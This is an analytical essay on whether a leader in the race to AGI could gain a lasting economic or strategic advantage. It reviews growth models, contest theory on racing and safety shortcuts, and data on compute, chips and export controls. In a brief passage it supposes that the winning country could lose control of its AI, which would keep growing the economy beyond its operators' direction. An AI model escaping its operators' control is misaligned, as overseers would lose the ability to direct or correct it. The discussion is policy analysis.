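Even a leader with 90 percent of world output might lose its position eventually. Its technology would approach the limits of what is possible, its growth would slow, and the others would catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that took 90 percent of the solar system's energy would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology, because the others couldn't use the energy it had taken.

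Other countries would have strong reasons to object. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the new resources in space. If it couldn't, those resources would make an existing lead permanent but would not create one.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, raised a more immediate problem. He told Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson conceded that he had overlooked this. Another reader suggested that a country that far outgrew its rivals would eventually have the technology to destroy their weapons. That may be true, but the leader would then be back to planning a disarming attack rather than winning by growth alone.

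### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson's argument depends on growth accelerating. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Sytsma (2026) looks for conditions under which an early lead would keep growing, including some without an intelligence explosion. He defines a decisive economic advantage (DEA) as a state in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time to matter. Being far ahead is not enough, because the gap might be closing. A DEA does not necessarily give the leader power to coerce anyone, and Sytsma allows that it might end.

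The model has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in four things:

- x, the quality of their technology
- z, how widely they want to use AI in their economies
- h, the hardware they have to run it on
- y, their income per person

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gaps change as follows.

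- Technology: dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)
- Deployment: dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The constants φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which one of the three gaps would grow or shrink by itself. The λs are usually negative, because knowledge spreads, followers adopt AI and rivals build data centres. For instance, if λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves about every five years. If λx is positive, better technology helps the leader improve its technology even faster, which Sytsma counts as an intelligence explosion.

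The other letters describe how the gaps affect one another. Wider use of AI generates data and experience that improve the technology (β), and better technology encourages wider use (ρ). Income pays for hardware (μ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage slows deployment (τ), and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

Income per person depends on technology, AI use and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investors move quickly, capital follows productivity, and the income gap is y = x + z (or x + h when hardware is scarce). If they move slowly, the income gap takes longer to open, but it still opens when the gaps in technology and AI use are already widening.

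### Two ways to pull ahead without an intelligence explosion

Suppose that λx and λz are both negative and hardware is plentiful. A technology gap of x can sustain a deployment gap of ρx/|λz|. To keep the technology gap from closing, the leader needs a deployment gap of at least |λx|x/β. If it gets more than it needs, both gaps grow. This gives the condition for what Sytsma calls a development flywheel:

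βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop between using AI and improving it, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a related loop, in which data from production helps to automate more tasks. That loop can lead to explosive growth in the long run, but automating almost every task takes a long time.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use its better technology more widely until it has more chips and data centres. It can buy them with its higher income, however, and then learn from the AI that they run. The gap grows if

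βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma calls this a hardware moat because the leader's spending keeps the follower from catching up. His illustrative cases show how differently the two conditions can turn out.

| | "Stable gap" | "Development flywheel" |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.15 each | −0.20 each |
| β and ρ | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| μ | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Flywheel condition | Met: 0.08 > 0.0225 | Met: 0.81 > 0.04 |
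| Hardware condition | Not met: 0.010 < 0.015 | Met: 0.09 > 0.02 |

The "stable gap" is therefore stable only because hardware is scarce. If both sides had unlimited chips, the gap would widen. Even with scarce hardware, the gap halves only about every 32 years, so most of it remains after the 20 years that Sytsma simulates.

In the "development flywheel" case, the leader pulls away with or without a hardware shortage. With a shortage, the logarithm of the income gap eventually doubles about every four and a half years. At that rate, a leader that was twice as rich would be four times as rich after one doubling and 16 times as rich after two. This happens even though all three λs are negative and each AI worker is only about as productive as a person.

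### What 4,000 simulations can tell us

Nobody knows the values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. About 21 percent of the runs converged, meaning the early lead wore off. In about 51 percent, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires growing about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the other 28 percent, the gap was growing but had not reached that size. The average leader in this group was only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, so a DEA in Sytsma's sense can look unremarkable for a long time.

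Longer head starts and faster investment made extreme gaps more common. The gap reached 100-fold in 39 percent of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62 percent of runs with a two-year head start and fast investment. The share of runs that converged barely changed. The feedback determined whether the two sides diverged, and the head start mostly affected how fast they did.

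Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 got there through the hardware moat and only two through the flywheel alone. The flywheel alone is rarely enough because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware, and the outcome then depends on the hardware condition. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs with an explosion took three years.

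These results depend heavily on how often Sytsma's method produces an intelligence explosion, so they do not mean that extreme dominance has a 50 percent chance of happening. He picks λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, and any value above zero produces an explosion, so about 62.5 percent of the runs assume one from the outset.

Roughly 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or 78 percent, reached the 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so runs did, which is between 5 and 6 percent. The equations always produce divergence when λx is positive, so all the converging runs must come from this second group, and they make up more than half of it. Someone who accepted all of Sytsma's other ranges but gave an intelligence explosion a 10 percent chance would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 percent.

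The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma starts with the recent pace of progress in AI software, equivalent to computing power doubling every six months. He supposes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, that half of it matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after others copy it. If the leader kept only a tenth, the upper limit would be about 0.21, and he would be assuming an explosion in 41 percent of the runs instead of 62.5 percent.

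Even less evidence supports the ranges for β and ρ. Sytsma lets both vary from 0 to 1 because there is no precedent for measuring them. His simulations help identify which mechanisms could produce a lasting gap, which is how he presents them, but they can't be used to estimate how likely such a gap is.

### Whether a follower could stop it

Sytsma reruns the cases that reached a 100-fold gap, but has the follower respond with one of two packages of measures once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand its hardware, and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows how often each package kept the gap below 100-fold for the rest of the 20 years.

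| Follower's response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one.

The contrast comes partly from how Sytsma set up the test. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which ends an explosion only if λx started below 0.06. About 12 percent of the positive values he draws from are that low. A stronger response or a weaker explosion would give a different answer. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs, so a success rate of 92.8 percent means strong denial failed in about six of them.

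Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this better for explosions than for the slower cases. In explosions, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and switching from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate at a fivefold gap.

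A follower would also need the means to carry out these policies. It could restrict the leader's chip supply only if it or its allies controlled something the leader needed to make chips. A follower with one fifth of the leader's income might have very little to bargain with.

### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, which rules out Jones's argument about bottlenecks from the start. In an appendix, Sytsma lets human and AI labour differ and finds that this does not necessarily prevent a DEA. But as long as people still do much of the important work, wider use of AI adds less to output, and the feedback through deployment is weaker.

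Sytsma also keeps the strength of each feedback constant, however large the gap becomes. In practice, a follower that was very far behind might gain much more from copying, and its government might try much harder. He notes that this would make runaway gaps less common and would generally stop them at some large but finite size. Sytsma represents the whole process of catching up with a single number, λx. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models it in more detail, with a follower that starts six months behind and advances through both its own research and knowledge that spreads from the leader.

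Sytsma's model has only two blocs, and they don't trade goods with each other. In Davidson's argument, trade is why a leader needs more than half of world output, and sales abroad are the main way it might lose its lead. Leaving out trade probably makes divergence look easier than it would be, at least if the leader's companies remain free to sell to anyone.

The model also compares income per person, whereas total output matters more for military power and for claiming new resources. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if American income per person were 100 times China's, total American output would be only about 25 times China's. That would still be an overwhelming lead, but a small country with the same per-person advantage over a large one might have a much smaller lead in total output.

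Finally, Sytsma assumes that AGI works reliably and does what its operators want. In his simulations, the leader can hand almost all of its work to AI, grow 100 times as rich as its rival and remain in charge of everything it has built. If it lost control of its AI, the same feedback would keep growing the economy, but the winning country would no longer be running it.

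## How a contest for one prize favours the strong and the reckless

Davidson and Sytsma assume that someone already leads and ask how far that leader could pull away. The second premise of the case for winning is that economic and institutional strength decides who gets the lead in the first place. Contest theory, a branch of economics, studies how much people spend to win a prize and how likely they are to get it. It suggests that strength helps a lot but doesn't guarantee victory, and that a close race also rewards contestants who take risks with everyone's safety.

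### What strength buys

In an all-pay contest, every contestant pays but only one wins. A race to AGI is roughly like this, because a company that comes second doesn't get back what it spent on chips, electricity and salaries, though it may still have useful products to sell.

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth $90 billion. A unit of effort costs the stronger company $1 billion and the weaker one $2 billion.

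In a lottery contest, each unit of effort works like a raffle ticket. The stronger company buys 20 tickets and the weaker one buys 10. Each stops there because another ticket would cost it more than it would add to its expected winnings. Each spends $20 billion, and the stronger company wins two thirds of the time.

In an all-pay auction, the company that makes the most effort is certain to win. The weaker company would never buy more than 45 units of effort, because 45 would cost it as much as the prize is worth. The stronger company could guarantee victory by buying slightly more than 45, but if the weaker company expected that, it would stay out, and the stronger one would have wasted most of its money. Both therefore have to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its plan alone, the stronger company picks a random amount between 0 and 45. The weaker company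 stays out half the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range. The stronger company always wins when its rival stays out and wins half the time when its rival competes, so it wins three quarters of the time.

| Weaker side's cost per unit of effort | Stronger side wins a lottery contest | Stronger side wins an all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as high | 60% | 67% |
| 2 times | 67% | 75% |
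| 5 times | 83% | 90% |
| 10 times | 91% | 95% |

AI research probably has elements of both an auction and a lottery. It is more like an auction if progress depends mostly on compute, and more like a lottery if progress depends on a few lucky ideas.

In both contests, wanting the prize more has the same effect as being stronger. A company that pays $2 billion per unit but values victory at $180 billion has the same odds as one that pays $1 billion and values it at $90 billion. An actor desperate for power can therefore make up for fairly weak resources if somebody will lend it the money.

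### Who would compete at all

Weaker contestants might not enter. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models teams that try to maximise their chance of winning, provided they don't expect to lose money. The prize is worth 1, and a team's chance of success is ax/(b + x + y), where x is its own investment, y is its rival's, a is the best chance its technology allows, and b is the difficulty of the research.

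If each unit of investment costs c, the team breaks even when total investment reaches a/c − b. The team with the highest break-even point keeps investing until total investment reaches that point. Any weaker team would then lose money by investing, so only the most competitive team takes part, or several teams if they are equally competitive.

This result depends on the strongest team caring more about victory than about profit. Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.1 for both teams, and the weaker team again pays twice as much per unit. If the stronger team wants to win at any price it can afford, it invests 0.8, its rival stays out, and it succeeds 80 percent of the time. If it wants the largest profit instead, it invests only 0.225. The weaker team then finds it worthwhile to invest 0.125, and their chances are 45 and 25 percent. (The rest of the time, nobody succeeds.)

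Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of teams competing for AGI would probably never be very large. As evidence, they cited the dominance of Amazon, IBM and Google in American patent applications for machine learning. They seem to have been right that there would be few contestants, but patents were a poor guide to which ones, since only Google is among today's leaders.

They wanted governments to make the race less attractive and to steer it. A government could announce a tax on the winner that rose with the danger of its AGI, up to 100 percent for the most dangerous. It could also use public procurement to coordinate research and require safety features, and pay second prizes for useful systems that fell short of AGI. They accepted that second prizes would make public control more urgent, because in their model these prizes lead teams to invest more, which also makes AGI more likely.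 A more basic problem is that the tax only deters a team that expects the government to be able to collect it, which is doubtful if the prize is power over everyone else.

### Trading safety for speed

Besides spending more money, a team can speed up by skipping safety work, which does it no harm unless something goes wrong. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice.

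Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the safe AI, and at e = 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

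Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(en)

or, if this is above 1, the teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity both lower s.

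If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on Δ, the capability gap between the top two teams. To win, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by more than Δ. It won't find this worthwhile if the leader's safety is at most Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. The leader therefore chooses that level of safety, or full safety if its lead is at least e. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has only a 30 percent chance of being safe. If enmity were half as strong, the chance would be 60 percent with the same lead.

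In the third case, each team knows only its own capability, and the less capable teams cut more corners. The table shows the probability of disaster when μ is 1.

| | Nobody knows any capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

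These figures come from a very stylised model and are not forecasts, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size. Reducing enmity always helps. Having fewer teams usually helps too, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capabilities. In that case, the most capable of many teams is likely to be very capable, and so has little reason to cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams were safest when they had no information about the race. Such a team must choose one safety level for all situations, whereas a team that knows the race is close will skimp on safety to stay ahead.

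### Close races and careful leaders

The most capable team always wins in this model, whatever the teams know. All the teams have the same level of enmity and follow the same strategy, so competition makes the strongest team reckless, but a weaker team never wins by being reckless.

Real contestants differ in how much risk they will accept. Suppose that, under the same scoring rule, two teams are equally capable on average, but one insists on a safety level of 0.9 while the other accepts 0.4. The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than 0.5. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, this happens one time in eight. If they range from 0 to 5, so that capability matters more, the careful team wins about 40 percent of the time.

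A close race favours willingness to take risks as well as strength. Rendall and colleagues warn that people willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. They also think officials could come to tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind.

A large lead lets a cautious leader stay cautious, though it can't make a reckless leader careful. But a careful actor that tries to build such a lead could end up in a closer race than it started with, if its opponents respond strongly enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

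### A catastrophe that cancels out

One might hope that a terrible enough risk would frighten everyone into slowing down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it might not. In his model, which he first circulated in December 2025, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The leader pays I to deploy it. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are:

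- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D, the expected cost of catastrophe, is the same for both. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out, and the player prefers to lead whenever

V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the catastrophe doesn't appear in this condition at all. A player with no rival would still take it into account, and would deploy only if

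V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

Suppose deployment costs 10, a catastrophe would cost each player 500, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. Without a rival, a player would wait until AGI was worth 137.5. With a rival, it would rush to deploy any AGI worth more than 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe would raise the top of the region to 262.5 but leave the bottom at 12.5.

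Contestants who think they are more careful than their rivals have an even stronger reason to hurry. If a player believes that its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, it expects going first to cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. In the example this reduction is worth 50, so the player would rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even if AGI had no economic value. It would hurry more if the catastrophe were worse. Tan sees this reasoning in how Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run competing companies, have justified their work on AI. Even if their concern about safety is sincere, it is no reason in this model to expect them to slow down.

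Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerted everyone to the danger, would do little by itself. People would raise their estimates of D, but D cancels out.

### Sharing the prize

If the follower got half of the prize, neither player would gain anything by going first, and the rush would stop. Tan calculates the smallest share that removes the suicide region:

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

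In the example this is about 48 percent. Players would then deploy only when AGI was worth 262.5, the value at which their combined expected gains would cover their combined expected losses.

By Tan's formula, sharing the prize would only partly reduce the incentive to rush. Some people object that the prize was never indivisible, since followers in AI have recently been only months behind and the runner-up in a race to AGI might do quite well. But a follower's share of 25 percent would raise the threshold for rushing only from 12.5 to 25. When the possible catastrophe is very large compared with the cost of deployment, only a nearly equal split removes the incentive.

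In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one way to split the prize, a windfall clause, in which a developer promises in advance to share any extraordinary profits from AI. Tan imagines a version in a treaty that would guarantee the loser a payment. But the loser would have to believe the payment would come, and a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay. The clause is therefore most credible if AGI makes its owner very rich but not all-powerful.

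Tan's other suggestion is to make the leader post a large sum of money before deployment and forfeit it if the AGI had no independent safety certificate. Since only the leader could lose this money, the penalty wouldn't cancel out. To remove the suicide region completely, the sum would have to be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still raise the threshold somewhat.

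Contestants could also share the technology as they develop it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much compute to put into making AI more capable. They race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. They would then slow down to the pace they would choose if they decided together. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep a lot to themselves, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

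In Gan's main scenario, the laboratories finish in 18 months if they race, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they finish in 69 months and the probability is about 4 percent. He takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates.

He attributes about 65 percent of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, or 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75. Most of the rest comes from each laboratory ignoring the danger it creates for the others. He assumes that laboratories put half of their compute into this research and works out how much the prize would have to matter to them to explain that share, rather than measuring how strongly they respond to it. If they use that much compute for some other reason, such as overconfidence about safety,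 the contest explains less of the difference in risk.

### Whether anyone has to deploy

The catastrophe cancels out only because Tan assumes the race is already under way, so if one player waits, the other will deploy. Suppose AGI is worth 100 in his example. A player who expects its rival to deploy loses 100 by following and only 30 by leading, so it rushes. If it expects its rival to wait, it loses nothing by waiting too but still loses 30 by leading, so the size of the catastrophe makes waiting the better choice.

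In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study the decision to race. The first country to reach AGI gets A, the second gets B, and both lose c if either speeds up at the expense of safety. If only one speeds up, the other's chance of being first falls from 0.5 to x. A country that speeds up alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

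If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country speeds up whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20. If the loss from the shared danger is more than 20, each country would rather hold back as long as the other does, but would still speed up if its rival did, because it would then suffer the danger anyway. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

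Even a fairly low risk of doom may be enough to make restraint possible. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, a 10 percent chance is enough if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold rises to 50 percent if the harm of doom and the benefit of winning are equal in size. A commenter pointed out that the people in charge might value winning very highly, since superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. The commenter also thought a rival's victory might not be so bad if the rival shared many of one's values, which would lower the stakes for everyone.

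Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, whereas he describes a race that has already begun. But such a race can still stop if the contestants come to expect restraint from one another. A warning shot might then matter after all, because it could convince each side that the other was frightened too.

### Watching a rival stop

Such expectations are easier to form if contestants can see what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research becomes more dangerous as it advances. Eventually the danger becomes so great that each firm would stop if its rival had already stopped. If each can see immediately when the other stops, either can safely stop first because it knows the other will follow. The race therefore ends by that point.

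Whether the firms avoid disaster depends on how fast news travels and how much they trust each other. If news travels slowly enough, both may keep going until disaster strikes. They always keep going if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. At middling levels of trust, faster news can cause trouble, because a firm may prefer to wait for its rival to stop first.

This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because they modelled a different kind of information. Their teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose a safety level once, so they can't respond if a rival slows down.

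Company heads have at least said they would like to slow down together. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. That September, Amodei called for slower development, and Hassabis, Altman and Musk supported the idea. Saying this is easier than doing it, and critics have warned that government limits could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

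Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties. Gan expects it not to slow the race, since each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster. He also finds that if one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the world becomes much less safe than it would be under a rule that bound everyone.

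In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the harder restraint is to sustain, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. When restraint holds in this model, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws even, while the leader pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up. The stronger firm may therefore have to give up its lead to be careful.

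## What money, chips and energy contribute

In contest theory, the stronger side is the one that spends less per unit of effort. In a race to AGI, economic strength is the ability to turn capital, chips, electricity and skilled people into training runs, research experiments and deployed AI workers. A training run produces a new model. Researchers use experiments, many of them small training runs, to learn how to make the next model better. Deployed AI workers are copies of a finished model that earn money or do research. A rich country that can't get the chips, or must wait another four years for the electricity to run them, is weak in this contest.

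### How quickly money buys the rest

Of the three, capital moves fastest. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of the industry's money now comes from customers. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July.

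Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. Anyone with money can order them, but all buyers depend on the same few factories, and new ones are slow to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's best chips, announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The best AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies can make. It consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle.

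*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre project typically takes two to four years from approval to running chips.

| Country | Months from approval to operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These figures leave out the time needed to find land and get planning permission, and individual projects vary widely. OpenAI had the first phase of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months. The data centre operator Colt took six years to open a smaller site in Mumbai after buying the land.

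Many of the delays come from waiting for electricity. In most of the United Kingdom, a grid connection can take five years or more, so some developers build their own generators on site. The availability of electricity matters much more than its price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Opening a year late would cost it about $550 million, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost $441 million. On these figures, a company should be willing to pay twice the normal price for power to avoid a year's delay.

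Skilled people can change employers in weeks, but they take many years to educate. China has an advantage here because, as Adamson, Khan and colleagues point out in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, it produces more science and engineering PhDs than the United States. However, Dan Wang argues in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) that American laboratories attract many Chinese researchers with higher salaries and far more compute.

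### Who has the compute

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing capacity was in the United States in 2025, and less than a twentieth was in the European Union. Wang puts American capacity at about seven times China's. Together, these estimates imply that China has roughly a tenth of the world's total.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. By that measure, Huawei's output would total 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million.

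| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of advanced AI compute | About 75% | Roughly 10% | Under 5% |
| Spending plans | $650 billion in 2026 by four companies | $53 billion over three years by Alibaba, and a $295 billion national plan | About €30 billion for seven large sites |
| 2026 output of the main AI chip designer, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) | No comparable company |

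The figures for Alibaba and the four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) come from Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress in April 2026. The Chinese national plan appears in CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*. The American chip figure needs a caveat because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands.

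Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic benefits if people believe this estimate, because it competes with Chinese laboratories and wants the American government to restrict their access to chips. But Epoch AI's figures support the estimate for 2026, putting Huawei at just under 4 percent and at most 6 percent.

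The largest data centres show a similar gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI sites in China. They counted its cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much power the equipment inside could draw, and used Huawei's sales to judge which chips it probably contained. They estimated its capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

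Huawei's Horinger site should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A site that size would have been the world's largest in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then. If that pace continues, Horinger will have about 3 percent of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

Europe has money but has been slow to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all its major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. The European Commission wants to support large computing centres called gigafactories. It received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, the month OpenAI's Abilene site received its first chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000. Nobody had started building a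 gigafactory by June 2026. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe planned seven for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*. Anthropic alone now spends about that much on compute each year.

A few companies have more compute than most countries. Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's total. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s, more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year.

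Companies also rent compute from one another, so the owner of a data centre may not be the company that trains models in it. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, an older site owned by SpaceX's AI division.

### What export controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls also cover the machines and memory that Chinese companies would need to make such chips themselves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts". Nvidia responded to the first rules with the H800, a degraded version of its H100 chip for the Chinese market.

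Export controls have held back Chinese chip production. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and it fits only about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC. Memory now limits production even more. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

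These estimates are consistent with Huawei's decision to put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The estimates would look wrong if Huawei were making more chips than it could sell.

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry faster than it otherwise would have. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already investing heavily in chips before the controls began. Both claims could be true. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but it thinks China may have better lithography machines of its own after that. The controls may therefore have delayed China by several years while making it a stronger competitor in the 2030s.

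Smuggling is one way around the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

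At about $40,000 each, $10 billion would buy 250,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or roughly 625,000 H100-equivalents. The number actually smuggled is probably lower, because servers cost more than the chips inside them and many of the chips were probably older models. But even half as many H100-equivalents would equal more than a third of Huawei's production in 2026. Smuggling on this scale makes a large difference to China, even though it is a small share of the 23 million H100-equivalents Nvidia produces a year.

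Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The law controlled the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

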